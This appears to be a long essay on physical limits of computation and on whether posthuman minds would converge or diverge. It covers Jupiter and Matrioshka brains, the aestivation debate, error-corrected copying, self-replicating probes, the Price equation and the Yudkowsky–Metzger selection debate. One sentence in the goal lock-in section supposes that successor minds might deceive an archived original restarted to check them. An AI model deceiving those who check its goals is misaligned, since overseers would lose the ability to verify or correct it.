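If only one operation in a million needs an erasure, each computer in the radiator example does a million times as many operations, and the comparison between them stays the same. But the error rate also depends on temperature. If an energy barrier of height *B* holds a bit in place, the chance that heat will knock the bit over the barrier is proportional to e^(−*B*/*kT*). For a barrier of 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly the strength of a molecular bond, this factor is 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at 300 K and about 10⁻¹⁰⁵ at 30 K. A colder machine therefore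 has fewer errors to correct, so reversible computing strengthens the case for cold machines, up to a point. Cosmic rays and faulty programs cause errors at any temperature, and a very cold machine has trouble shedding even the little heat that comes from correcting them. Sandberg found that when errors come from both heat and other sources, a moderate temperature allows the largest nearly reversible computer that doesn't overheat.

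Reversible machines also have to run slowly to save energy. In many designs, the energy lost per operation rises roughly in proportion to speed. With a fixed power supply, an owner could therefore build four times as many elements, run each at half the speed, and get twice as many operations per second. This suits someone with spare matter, but it would delay a single long calculation whose steps must be done in order.

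### Planets and shells that think

A "Jupiter brain" is a computer the size of a planet or larger. Sandberg sketched three such machines, which he named Zeus, Uranos and Chronos. The last two rows of the table below follow from the temperatures and sizes he gave them.

| | Zeus | Uranos | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Diamond-like sphere, 9,000 km in radius | Swarm around a star, as far out as the Earth is from the Sun | Sphere of quark matter, 100 km in radius |
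| Temperature | 4 K | 395 K | About 10⁹ K |
| Erasures per second | 2.6 × 10³² | 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ | 7 × 10⁵³ |
| Erasures per joule | 2.6 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Time for light to cross | 0.06 seconds | 17 minutes | 0.0007 seconds |

Zeus runs almost entirely on reversible circuits and gives off only 10¹⁰ watts, about as much as ten nuclear reactors generate. Cables for long-distance connections take up nearly all its volume, and its computing elements form a layer around them little more than a kilometre thick. Uranos, the swarm, uses large amounts of starlight and erases about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus. (Sandberg's text puts the ratio at 10²², which doesn't match his own rates.) Sandberg suggested combining the two, with the swarm processing information and Zeus-like bodies outside it storing information. Even one builder with one purpose might therefore want more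 than one kind of hardware.

Chronos is the fastest, but it probably can't exist as Sandberg specified it. It packs about 5 × 10³⁵ kilograms into a radius of 100 kilometres, and by the formula in his paper, that much matter normally collapses into a black hole at any radius below about 700,000 kilometres. He relied on rotation to prevent the collapse, but a body that small could carry less than a thousandth of the necessary spin, even if all its matter moved at nearly the speed of light.

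Robert Bradbury's Matrioshka Brain, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is a set of computer shells around a star, meant to use all of the star's energy several times over. Bradbury (1999) estimated that it would consume about 10²⁶ watts and 10²⁶ kilograms of construction material. Each shell runs on the waste heat of the shell inside it, and the outermost is nearly as cold as the background radiation of space. Together, the shells can't erase more bits than one ideal shell at the outermost temperature, because they divide the same temperature drop between them. But the inner shells can compute faster and with shorter delays.

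*Reversible computing & MBrains* (Bradbury, 1999), a mailing-list message, listed candidate materials for the layers, from titanium carbide and diamond to silicon and high-temperature superconductors. Each material has its own limits on operating temperature, and Bradbury assumed that no one type of computer would be best at every temperature. Wei Dai, another contributor to the discussion, had objected that the design collects energy, computes and erases in the same place. He preferred a single supercooled sphere that erases nothing itself and sends its unwanted bits to the edge of the civilization, or to black holes, for disposal.

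Bradbury replied that cooling anything below the 2.7 K cosmic background uses a great deal of energy, and that even below 50 to 100 K the radiators become so large that communication suffers. He also quoted a calculation from Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*, in which a cubic metre of molecular machinery running at one gigahertz gives off 10¹² watts, more than any cooling system could remove. The heat objection is decisive against dense hardware that erases bits at full speed, but much weaker against Dai's sphere, which would hardly erase anything. Dai wanted the most computation from each joule, whereas Bradbury wanted to use a star's power as it arrived, with the parts as close together as their heat allowed.

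Colder and larger designs can look even better in theory. Sandberg calculated that, given his assumptions about efficiency, a shell around the Sun would erase the most bits at 6 K. Its radius would be 630 light-hours, more than 4,500 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and he rejected it because of the material it would need and the signal delays. (His formula gives 3.5 × 10⁴⁸ erasures per second, a small fraction of the figure he printed.) *A Black Cloud of Computation* (Centauri Dreams, 2021) describes a proposal to put a computer in the wind of gas and dust from an ageing giant star. The computer would weigh about as much as the Earth, work best between 150 and 200 K, and need rebuilding about every 300 years. Sandberg concluded that "tremendous diversity is possible" within the physical limits.

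### Ever denser machines

Two proposals contradict that conclusion and predict convergence on one kind of computer. Dvali and Osmanov (2023), in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, describe black-hole computers as "universal attractor points" in the progress of any civilization that lasts long enough. They assume only that every civilization is subject to the same quantum physics and gravity, even if it is made of particles unknown to us, and they make no claims about software.

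Storing a bit in a box of size *R* ordinarily takes an energy of about *ħc*/*R*, so smaller memories need more energy per bit. Some systems can store bits with much less energy, and Dvali and Osmanov argue that black holes hold the most information for their size among these. But reading a bit stored with energy *ε* takes at least *ħ*/*ε* seconds, so bits stored with less energy take longer to read. Dvali and Osmanov therefore expect civilizations to make many microscopic black holes instead of a few large ones, even though this gives up a great deal of memory. A black hole's capacity grows as the square of its mass, so a thousand equal small holes hold a thousandth as much as one hole with their combined mass.

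Black holes are also best only for a given size, not for a given mass. Lloyd's litre of hot plasma holds more than 10¹⁴ times as many bits as a black hole of the same mass. A civilization would prefer the black hole only if it were short of room rather than matter, and space has plenty of room. It would also need an enormous memory before the advantage mattered. By Dvali and Osmanov's own estimate, ten billion quantum bits in a device one centimetre across need less energy than is contained in the mass of a single electron.

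The practical difficulties are severe. By Lloyd's estimate, a one-kilogram black hole evaporates in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, the same time Dvali and Osmanov give for reading its memory. The evaporation releases as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb. Nobody knows whether anyone could program such an object, and Lloyd left the question to a future theory of quantum gravity. Dvali and Osmanov's idea is testable in principle. Small black holes should give off intense radiation, including neutrinos, and they calculate that the IceCube detector in Antarctica could detect civilizations of this kind if there were enough of them.

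In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart made the broader claim that all advanced civilizations move their computing into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms, until they end up in something like a black hole and disappear from view. He compared this to the development of an embryo, in which many details vary but the end state is predictable. Part of his evidence is that energy flow per kilogram has tended to rise from stars to living things to machines. The Sun produces about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, while a person uses more than one.

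The physics supports only part of this. Compression shortens delays, but in Lloyd's calculation it adds no operations per second and reduces memory. It also makes cooling harder, because a smaller computer has less surface to shed heat from. If a spherical computer shrinks to half its radius and uses the same power, it has a quarter of the surface, so its temperature and the energy needed for each erasure both rise by 41%. Smart's trend is a reasonable prediction for minds that value speed above everything else, but he needs a further argument to show that all advanced intelligences would value it that much.

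### Waiting for a colder universe

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same limits and argue for computing in the cold. Milan Ćirković and Bradbury predicted that advanced civilizations would migrate to the cold outskirts of galaxies. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed that they might do better to wait. As the universe expands, its background radiation cools from about 3 K today towards a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, which it will reach in some 1.4 trillion years. By Landauer's formula, a joule will then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does now. A civilization that wanted as much computation as possible would collect its materials early and then lie dormant, or aestivate, as some animals do through a hot summer. By this reckoning, the mass-energy of the Earth alone, used then, would power more computation than that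 of the whole observable universe used today.

The trade-off from the radiator example also applies to a whole civilization. If it sheds its heat as radiation, its erasures per second grow in proportion to its power raised to the ¾, while the total from a fixed store of energy falls in proportion to its power raised to the −¼. Sandberg and colleagues considered several ways of spending the ordinary matter in a supercluster of galaxies. Using it up before protons decay, which they assumed would happen in 10³³ years, yields 10⁸⁰ erasures. Running close to the final temperature yields 10¹¹⁵, but each erasure then causes a pause of 100 quadrillion years. They considered 10⁹³ erasures at 10⁻⁸ K more realistic.

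Charles Bennett himself replied, with Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel, in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They accept the calculation for one special case, in which the energy store can supply work but can't absorb disorder, so all the disorder has to go into the background radiation. They point out that the real universe is full of things that can absorb it. Erasure uses up negentropy, the difference between the entropy (roughly, disorder) that a system has and the most it could have. Erasing one bit of error takes one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

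Suppose a civilization has two blocks of metal, one at 300 K and the other at 600 K, and each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin. An ideal engine between them can power bit erasures and move the resulting entropy into the colder block until both reach 450 K. Their combined entropy can rise by 1,000 × ln(450²/(300 × 600)), or 118 joules per kelvin. Dividing by *k* ln 2 gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ erasures. This number doesn't depend on the background temperature, so waiting a trillion years for it to cool would not allow any more erasures.

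On this view, a civilization has no reason to wait while it can still gain control of more matter or use any such difference within the matter it controls. Even after that, it could enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use that as a new place to put disorder. Bennett and colleagues leave open whether waiting would help beyond that point in a realistic model of the universe.

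The reply seems right about the thermodynamics, and Sandberg agreed that it summarized the original argument fairly. Although a machine that radiates its waste heat into space still gets more computation from each joule at 30 K than at 300 K, the reply removes a reason for all patient civilizations to behave alike by doing almost nothing for a trillion years.

Sandberg and colleagues themselves noted that any explanation requiring all civilizations to behave alike fails if even one civilization, or one group within a civilization, behaves differently. The same objection applies to Smart's argument.

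### A ceiling and a trade-off

None of the limits specifies a design for a computer. Landauer's formula includes the temperature but not the material, so ideal erasers made of silicon and of superconductors would use the same energy per bit at the same temperature. Recent work treats the limits as upper bounds for very different systems. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) applies them to living things, and gives a maximum of 10¹²⁰ operations on 10¹²⁰ bits for the universe so far. Scharf and Witkowski treat capacity, energy and substrate as separate constraints on the computation possible in any place, including the surface of a planet.

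A physical limit also restricts how far ahead the best design can be. If an existing computer reaches 90% of a limit, no rival can beat it on that measure by more than about 11%. If its owner shut it down to rebuild it, even a replacement that reached the limit would have to run for nine times the rebuilding period to make up the lost work. Yudkowsky's expectation that one design would win by a wide margin is therefore most plausible while designs are still far below the limits, but he had mature technology in mind, for which it is least plausible.

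Machines running in different conditions, such as at 30 K and 300 K, still differ widely in performance, but which is better depends on the job. Physical limits therefore leave a family of good designs along a trade-off curve, each best for some combination of deadline, supplies and type of problem. Most conceivable computers are probably not on that curve, because some other computer beats them in speed, memory, efficiency and delay alike.

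This weakens the premise that differing goals would not prevent a common design. Minds with different goals can need different computers, even though almost all of them would want more computation. A mind that wants to prove one very long theorem needs to run steps in quick succession, while a mind that wants to preserve every memory of its ancestors needs storage. Their ideal computers differ even if both minds have perfect knowledge of physics. They would agree on a design only if they were also equally patient, faced the same circumstances and favoured the same kinds of problem.

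Advanced civilizations might still converge on one basic element that works along the whole curve. Margolus's crystal of identical parts could run slowly in the cold and quickly near a star, in blocks of any size. The known limits neither require nor exclude such an element. Bradbury's list of materials is evidence against it, because materials that work at 1,000 K tend to differ from those that work at 10 K, but the list reflects what engineers knew in 1999. If the element exists, advanced civilizations could all use the same parts and still build computers as different as Zeus and Uranos.

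## Whether copying can be made free of error

In September 2000 Leitl called it "a rather safe bet" that postbiological creatures would copy themselves imperfectly while resources ran short. Samantha Atkins replied on 28 September that their replication could be "as perfect as desired and as mutable as desired". But by the end of the message she conceded that resources would run short, because programs can copy themselves much faster than anyone can gather matter and energy. The computing hardware itself would therefore become something to fight over.

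The second premise of the case for divergence is that copies vary because copying is imperfect. If Atkins was right about copying, this is true only for posthumans who want their copies to vary. She didn't say how anyone would achieve perfect copying, but computer engineers have a method for reducing copying errors, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out how much it could reduce them.

### How many errors a design can survive

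In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be for selection to preserve a design. Suppose a design consists of *L* units, such as the letters of a DNA molecule or the bits in a file, and copying gets each unit wrong with probability *u*, whatever happens to the others. The chance that a copy contains no errors at all is

$$(1-u)^L \approx e^{-uL}$$

Suppose also that the intact design leaves σ times as many copies as its damaged versions do. Errors use up part of this advantage, so the design keeps its place in the population only if *σe*^(−*uL*) is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives

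$$uL < \ln\sigma$$

The left side is the expected number of errors per copy. A design that leaves ten times as many copies as its damaged versions can tolerate an average of 2.3 errors per copy, while one with a 1% advantage can tolerate only about one error per hundred copies. The error threshold is the error rate at which the two sides are equal. For a given error rate, the same formula sets the largest amount of information a replicator can preserve, and *Quasispecies in population of compositional assemblies* describes the threshold in these terms.

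*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) uses a model of two types to explain what happens beyond the threshold. In one example, the better type has three offspring and the worse type two, but errors spoil the better type's offspring twice as often. When errors spoil half of the better type's offspring and a quarter of the worse type's, each parent of either type leaves an average of 1.5 true copies. At any higher error rate, the worse type takes over because errors spoil fewer of its offspring. Biologists call this an error catastrophe, but Bull and colleagues stress that it isn't an extinction, since the population can keep growing after the type that better withstands errors replaces the one that has more offspring. Researchers have looked for this effect in experiments at high mutation rates.

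Early life probably faced a severe form of this problem. Eigen estimated that a molecule that copies itself without correcting machinery can be only about a hundred letters long, which is far too short to hold the instructions for such machinery. Later work on real RNA enzymes raised the limit to seven or eight thousand letters. Designers can avoid this problem by building the correcting machinery before they make the first copy.

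A posthuman mind might have 10¹⁵ bits, about one for each connection between nerve cells in a human brain on the higher estimates. If the intact mind leaves twice as many copies as its damaged versions, ln σ is 0.69, and the error rate has to stay below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ per bit. At a raw error rate of 10⁻⁸ per bit, each copy would contain about ten million errors, and selection could not preserve the design.

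### Voting on every bit

The simplest remedy is to store several copies of the mind and take the majority value for each bit. If each copy has a given bit wrong with probability *p*, a vote among three fails only when at least two are wrong about that bit, which has a probability of about 3*p*². A vote among five fails with a probability of about 10*p*³. For *p* = 10⁻⁸, these probabilities are about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻²³.

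| Stored copies | Error rate per bit | Expected errors per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10 million |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.3 |
| 5 | 10⁻²³ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻³¹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Three stored copies bring the mind's error rate below the error threshold, but about a quarter of its offspring still carry at least one mistake. A lineage can therefore be accurate enough to survive and still supply enough variation for evolution, as Leitl's argument requires. With five stored copies, only one offspring in a hundred million has a mistake. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, estimates that self-copying spacecraft would need about 100 billion copyings to reach every star in the galaxy. Over that many copyings, five stored copies would still produce about a thousand flawed offspring, while with seven the chance of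 even one flaw would be about 1 in 30,000.

This accuracy need not require much energy. By Landauer's limit, a room-temperature checker that erases one bit for every bit it checks could check the whole mind using about three millionths of a joule. The extra memory is a bigger drawback, but engineers have codes that reach similar accuracy with much less extra memory than voting requires.

Stored copies also decay between votes. Suppose heat and radiation give each bit a 10⁻⁸ chance of flipping per year. A civilization that votes every year and writes the winning values back into all five copies gets the accuracy in the table. If it leaves the copies alone for a million years, about 1% of the bits in each will be wrong, and the vote will leave about ten billion errors in the mind. Ordinary computer memory needs similar maintenance. Wiley points out that the charge representing each bit constantly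 leaks away, and that the computer keeps restoring it with very few undetected errors.

A lineage can also stay uniform by discarding faulty copies instead of repairing them. The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that designers could build in restrictions on faulty reproduction, and Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a short number calculated from a whole file, and almost any change to the file changes the number. A good 128-bit checksum misses random damage about once in 3 × 10³⁸ cases. If a machine does not start when its checksum is wrong, every mutant is what Wiley calls a still-birth. Such a lineage dies out if its members leave fewer than one faultless copy each on average, but its design hardly varies while it lasts. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about self-copying nanodevices in a 2007 essay.

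Wiley supports his optimism by comparing probes to human cells. The cells of a human body divide about 10¹⁶ times in a lifetime, 100,000 times as often as probes would have to copy themselves to fill the galaxy. Yet many people never develop cancer. He infers that a runaway mutant among the probes should be about a hundred-thousandth as likely as cancer in one person. The comparison is loose, because a probe is very different from a cell and could mutate in many ways that don't resemble cancer. The voting arithmetic is better evidence, as long as errors occur independently in the stored copies.

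That is a strong assumption. Suppose a surge in a shared power supply corrupts the same bit in most of the stored copies with probability 10⁻¹⁸. However many copies the owner adds, the error rate can't fall below 10⁻¹⁸ per bit, so about one offspring in a thousand will have a mistake. The checking machinery can also introduce errors, for instance by overruling correct values. Voting also preserves any mistake in the original, because the copies agree on it.

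The best protection against shared faults is to keep the copies far apart, on different kinds of hardware, with checkers built by different designers. Someone who wanted to preserve a single mind forever would therefore have a reason to use more than one kind of hardware.

Backups also protect small populations. Bull and colleagues note that in a finite population, chance alone will eventually eliminate the best type, even below the error threshold, if no mutation ever restores it. A civilization of a few planet-sized minds might lose its best version to an accident, but it can restore that version if it has kept a copy in an archive.

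### A perfect blueprint and a faulty arm

A machine that reproduces must build a body as well as copy its blueprint, and it can make mistakes in the body even when the blueprint is perfect. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes C. Phoenix on "physical mutation", in which a robot arm with a construction error tends to build arms with the same error from an unchanged blueprint. It also quotes Yudkowsky asking whether machines could suffer from an equivalent of prions, which are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. Faults of this kind are heritable, so selection could act on them, and voting among copies of the blueprint would not detect them.

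In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) argued that copying errors would end any lineage of self-copying spacecraft. These probes are named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in principle how a machine could reproduce itself. Even at 1% of the speed of light, they could fill the galaxy in a few million years, yet NASA's Dawn spacecraft found no sign of one on Ceres or Vesta, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt.

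Kowald took his idea from cell biology. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins and are partly made of protein themselves, so faulty ribosomes can build even faultier ones. Mathematical models from the 1970s showed two possible outcomes. If accuracy is below a critical threshold, each generation of ribosomes works worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. Above that threshold, the error rate stabilizes, as it normally does in living cells.

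For probes, he offered what he called a toy model. After *n* generations, a probe works at a fraction *S* = 0.95ⁿ of the first probe's quality and takes 425/(*S* − 0.1) years to build the next one. The first copy takes 500 years and each later one takes longer, until *S* falls to 10% after 45 generations and copying stops. If the stars are 5 light-years apart and the probes travel at 1% of the speed of light, they cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000. They never get beyond 225 light-years, which perfect copiers would reach in 45,000 years.

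The collapse follows from the assumption that every generation inherits all of its parent's inaccuracy and adds more. Suppose instead that each probe passes on only half of its inaccuracy, and that construction adds five percentage points. The inaccuracy then goes from 5% to 7.5% to 8.75%, and it never exceeds 10%. More generally, if offspring inherit a fraction *a* of their parent's inaccuracy and construction adds an amount *b*, the inaccuracy settles at

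$$\frac{b}{1-a}$$

provided that *a* is less than 1. This is a simple version of the stable outcome in the ribosome models. It also means that an individual fault fades. When *a* is one half, less than a thousandth of the fault remains after ten generations.

A machine's offspring need not inherit all of its inaccuracy, because a workshop can make things more accurate than its own tools. If a machinist grinds three metal plates against one another in alternating pairs, all three become flat, however rough they were, because three surfaces can all fit one another only if they are flat. Light from a given kind of atom has the same wavelength near every star, so it can serve as a standard of length that no machine has to inherit from its parent.

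In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) answers Kowald by arguing that error-correcting codes protect the blueprint and so keep errors from accumulating into catastrophe, and that precision measurement and calibration may keep manufacturing accurate over the generations. He would also cap the number of generations, much as human cells can divide only a limited number of times. But codes don't address Kowald's main worry, which is that probes decline even when no bit of the blueprint changes, and Ellery's only source on manufacturing accuracy is a popular history of precision engineering. His answer is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it with a self-copying machine.

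Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) suggests that the obstacles are the ageing of materials on voyages of 10,000 years or more and the difficulty of making every necessary material and part without supplies from home. A probe that can't replace its own measuring instruments will eventually be unable to calibrate anything. Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) replies to readers who had pointed out that living things copy themselves. Cells don't need parts accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre. They tolerate many errors and lose most of their offspring, and selection acts on the survivors.

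Kowald's model leaves out selection, because all the probes of one generation decline equally. If some were better made than others, they would copy themselves sooner and their descendants would outnumber the rest, which could slow or stop the decline. So a lineage might escape the catastrophe in his model by measuring precisely enough to keep its members alike, or by reproducing wastefully and relying on selection, which requires them to differ.

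Differences between probes wouldn't necessarily produce many kinds of probe. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, modelled mutants that consume the probes they descend from. In their model, the mutants drive the original probes to extinction and spread through the galaxy, so one design replaces another.

Kowald concedes that engineers could build a probe that never deteriorates, but he argues that they would choose a quicker, less accurate design that eventually fails. Extra checks take time and equipment, and living engineers want results within their own lifetimes, which he puts at a few thousand years at most. Distant stars also matter less to them as sources of knowledge or danger.

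Kowald's reasoning is weak for posthumans. A mind that expects to last a million years has good reason to devote resources to accuracy, especially if it is copying itself. His explanation also fails if even one civilization behaves differently, as does the proposal that civilizations lie dormant. He does establish that perfect information doesn't guarantee a perfect machine, so a designer who wants identical descendants has to control the manufacturing as well.

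### Goals that last a trillion years

Keeping a mind's goals unchanged is largely a matter of preserving information. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, would allow people to preserve detailed specifications of many different goals perfectly, far into the future. Institutions built on AGI could then pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The proposal relies on digital error correction and on storing copies in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues think that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could interrupt such an institution.

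The storage part of this claim is easy to believe. If a mind of 10¹⁵ bits were kept in seven copies, with one bit in a hundred million flipping each year and a yearly majority vote to correct the errors, it would pick up an average of 0.00035 errors in a trillion years. The real figure would depend on faults that affect several copies at once and on whether anyone maintained the hardware for that long.

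Keeping the meaning of the stored goals fixed is harder than copying them exactly, because a mind that has learned a great deal may interpret the same instructions differently. One remedy is to keep an exact copy of the original mind and restart it from time to time to check whether its successors still pursue the original goals. But the copy might not understand what they were doing, and they might deceive it. The remedy also works better if the goals are stored in a separate part of the mind. If they depend on everything the mind knows, ordinary learning can change them even when there are no copying errors.

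The proposal applies to a wide variety of goals, so it gives civilizations no reason to converge on any particular set. If two civilizations have different goals when they begin to preserve them, error correction would prevent accidental drift within each civilization and leave their goals different.

Error-free copying can also favour uniformity when lineages compete directly. In a model where each type has a fixed fitness, whatever its rivals are doing, a population with a mutation rate of zero ends up containing only its fittest type, according to *Molecular evolution between chemistry and biology*.

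### Change by choice

Atkins also said that copying could be as mutable as desired, and some designers want mutation. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann required his self-reproducing machines to be capable of heritable mutation because he hoped that evolution would produce automata complex enough to solve real problems. A posthuman could use mutation under controlled conditions by making random changes to test copies and keeping the useful ones.

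An intelligence could also redesign itself on purpose. In the example with five stored copies, accidents change a bit about once in every hundred million generations. A single deliberate edit of a thousand bits changes as many bits as accidents would in a hundred billion generations. Error correction removes only copying errors, so deliberate changes can still produce variation. Reliable copying may also make redesign more attractive, because an owner with a perfect backup can undo a bad experiment.

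Two perfect copies of a mind begin to diverge as soon as they see different things, even if nobody intends it. Their descendants inherit those differences if each mind is copied as it is. Copying every generation from an archived original keeps descendants alike, but each generation then has to relearn what earlier ones learned.

Today's AI models vary even though computers copy their files with almost no errors. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Many are fine-tuned versions of others, meaning that someone trained an existing model further for a particular task. The paper compared the models' recorded traits and found that models related in this way resemble one another, as biological relatives do.

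Laufer and colleagues also found that two models with the same parent tend to be more alike than a parent and its offspring. Random mutation would usually produce the opposite result, because siblings would differ by two sets of accidents and each would differ from its parent by only one. The researchers describe the changes as fast and directed. The most likely explanation is that developers who start from the same model often make similar changes to it. The evidence comes from the descriptions and other data that accompany the models, so it doesn't show much about how similarly the models behave. Still, it suggests that deliberate changes can make separate lineages either more alike or more different, depending on whether their designers are trying to solve the same problems.

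## Whether natural selection acts on designed minds

Deliberate redesign can give posthumans plenty of heritable differences even without copying errors. The argument that they would diverge into many forms also requires natural selection to act on those differences, and a shortage of resources doesn't guarantee that it will.

The biologist Richard Lewontin listed the requirements for natural selection in 1970. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, call his list the most influential. Individuals in a population must differ from one another, the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. Suppose a civilization keeps a thousand kinds of mind and allows every mind exactly one successor of its own kind. The minds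 differ and their successors resemble them, but every kind reproduces at the same rate, so there is no natural selection.

### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions settle whether selection occurs at all. An equation published by George Price in the early 1970s measures how much it changes a population. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in roughly this form:

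$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\,z\right) + \sum_n x_n^{*}\,(z_n' - z_n)$$

Here *z* is any measurable trait, such as the size of a mind's memory, and Δ*z̄* is the change in its average over one generation. A type's fitness *f* is the number of copies it leaves, and *f̄* is the average fitness. The covariance is the part of the change that selection causes. It is positive if types with more of the trait tend to leave more copies than average, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

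The second term covers differences between parents and offspring. Each type *n* has a trait value *z*ₙ, its offspring have an average value *z*′ₙ, and *x*\*ₙ is the share of the new generation that descends from that type. Biologists mostly use this term for mutation. For designed minds, it also includes everything parents change on purpose.

Suppose minds with more memory leave slightly more copies, which raises the population's average memory by 0.1 units per generation, and every mind builds successors with 5 more units than it has. The average then rises by 5.1 units per generation, and selection accounts for about 2% of that rise. So a population can meet all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection even when design causes almost all of its change.

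Fitness in the equation is relative. A mind that saves every mind in the galaxy doesn't increase its own kind's share, because its rivals benefit equally.

### From one per cent to half

Suppose one lineage has 1% of the population and leaves 1.01 copies for every copy its rivals leave. The ratio of its numbers to theirs starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. It reaches half of the population when the ratio is 1 to 1, which takes

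$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.01} \approx 462 \text{ generations.}$$

The Price equation gives the same result step by step. In the first generation, the lineage gains about a hundredth of a percentage point. Once it makes up half the population, it gains a quarter of a point each generation. A lineage that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals needs seven generations to grow from 1% to half the population, and one with an advantage of 0.001% needs about 460,000.

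The time this takes depends on the length of a generation. Programs that copy themselves every minute complete 462 generations in less than eight hours. Minds that replace themselves every million years need 462 million years, and they will have many opportunities to redesign themselves in that time.

If nothing dies, selection can stop soon after it starts. A kilogram of machines that doubles every generation outweighs the Earth after 83 generations. In that time, the lineage with the 1% advantage grows only from 1% of the total to 2.3%. The machines have then used up the planet, so no more can be built, and the lineage stays at 2.3% as long as they all last.

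Occasional deaths restart selection, but it acts slowly. If accidents destroy 1% of the machines each year and the survivors replace them, the favoured lineage takes about 46,000 years to grow from 1% to half of the population. If accidents destroy only one machine in a million each year, it takes about 460 million years.

### The dispute of January 2004

Yudkowsky and Perry Metzger argued over these conditions in January 2004 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. Metzger had written that getting rid of selection would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation", because selection pressure exists wherever competitors for limited resources can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky answered that several more conditions were necessary. On 4 January, Metzger responded to them one by one.

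Metzger and Yudkowsky both assumed that resources would be limited, but Yudkowsky added that for natural selection to work, deaths must be frequent enough to free those resources. Metzger objected that many single-celled species evolve despite having no appreciable limit on their lifespan. This is a poor example because such cells escape only old age, and hunger, viruses and predators still kill them in enormous numbers. Metzger also expected deaths to remain common "when less prepared entities meet more prepared ones". This is a better answer, but it assumes that posthumans will fight.

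Yudkowsky's condition is too strong for a population that still has room to expand. Settlers who moved outward five light-years at a time would go through 462 generations over about 2,300 light-years, a small fraction of the galaxy's width. Selection could therefore be strong at the frontier even if nobody died.

The next condition was competition among several types with heritable characteristics. Metzger thought any change would create competing classes, but that is true only if offspring inherit the change and no common authority divides the resources. Two programs on a computer both need memory, but the owner decides how much each gets. A singleton, meaning one authority over a whole civilization, could divide its resources the same way.

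Yudkowsky also argued that natural selection requires substantial variation. Metzger replied that a little is enough to start with, that more arises over time, and that even differences in experience could give some minds an advantage. Metzger seems right about minds, since even perfect copies soon learn different things. But Yudkowsky is right about simple machines built from a checked blueprint, because error correction can keep the variation close to zero.

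Yudkowsky's conditions for natural selection included substantial differences in reproductive success and many generations. Metzger objected to the first, comparing small advantages to compound interest. He is right if there are enough generations, so the two conditions are easier to judge together. The effect of selection depends roughly on the size of the advantage multiplied by the number of generations. An advantage of 0.001% can transform a population of microbes, but it would make no noticeable difference to minds that reproduce a hundred times before the stars burn out.

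Metzger replied that breeders have changed animals astonishingly in about a dozen generations or fewer. He mentioned Russian experiments in domesticating wild animals. The experimenters allowed only the tamest animals to breed, which is far stronger selection than a 1% advantage, and they drew on differences that already existed in the population. The experiments show that few generations are needed when someone selects hard and knows what to select for, but they provide little evidence about how quickly undirected competition works.

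Metzger agreed that the correlation between heritable traits and fitness is crucial for DNA-based life, but thought it would matter less once parents designed their descendants. This was his weakest answer, because if a trait has no correlation with the number of copies, the covariance in the Price equation is zero and selection does not change that trait. Parents could still change it by design, but that change would fall under the equation's second term, which measures how descendants differ from their parents.

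Yudkowsky claimed more broadly that intelligence improves designs vastly faster than selection does. Metzger accepted that intelligence would guide much of the change, but expected competition to temper it, as he believed it does among companies and investment strategies. Both can be right, because designers may supply nearly all the improvements while competition determines which designers remain.

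### Companies and sealed machines

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) objected that Metzger's remark about gravitation didn't specify how much selection pressure there would be. Companies compete for limited resources, and some fail or spin off new companies. But much of a company's character comes from its chief officers, who can't divide in two. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, only about four generations of selection can accumulate. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million letters per generation, so a useful gene lasts long enough to spread through a population, and a second gene that depends on it can then spread too.

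He also compared how much information design and selection contribute. People may put a thousand bits of planning into a company, while its survival or bankruptcy adds only a few. Even if a market eliminates 99 of every 100 designs, this selection adds at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

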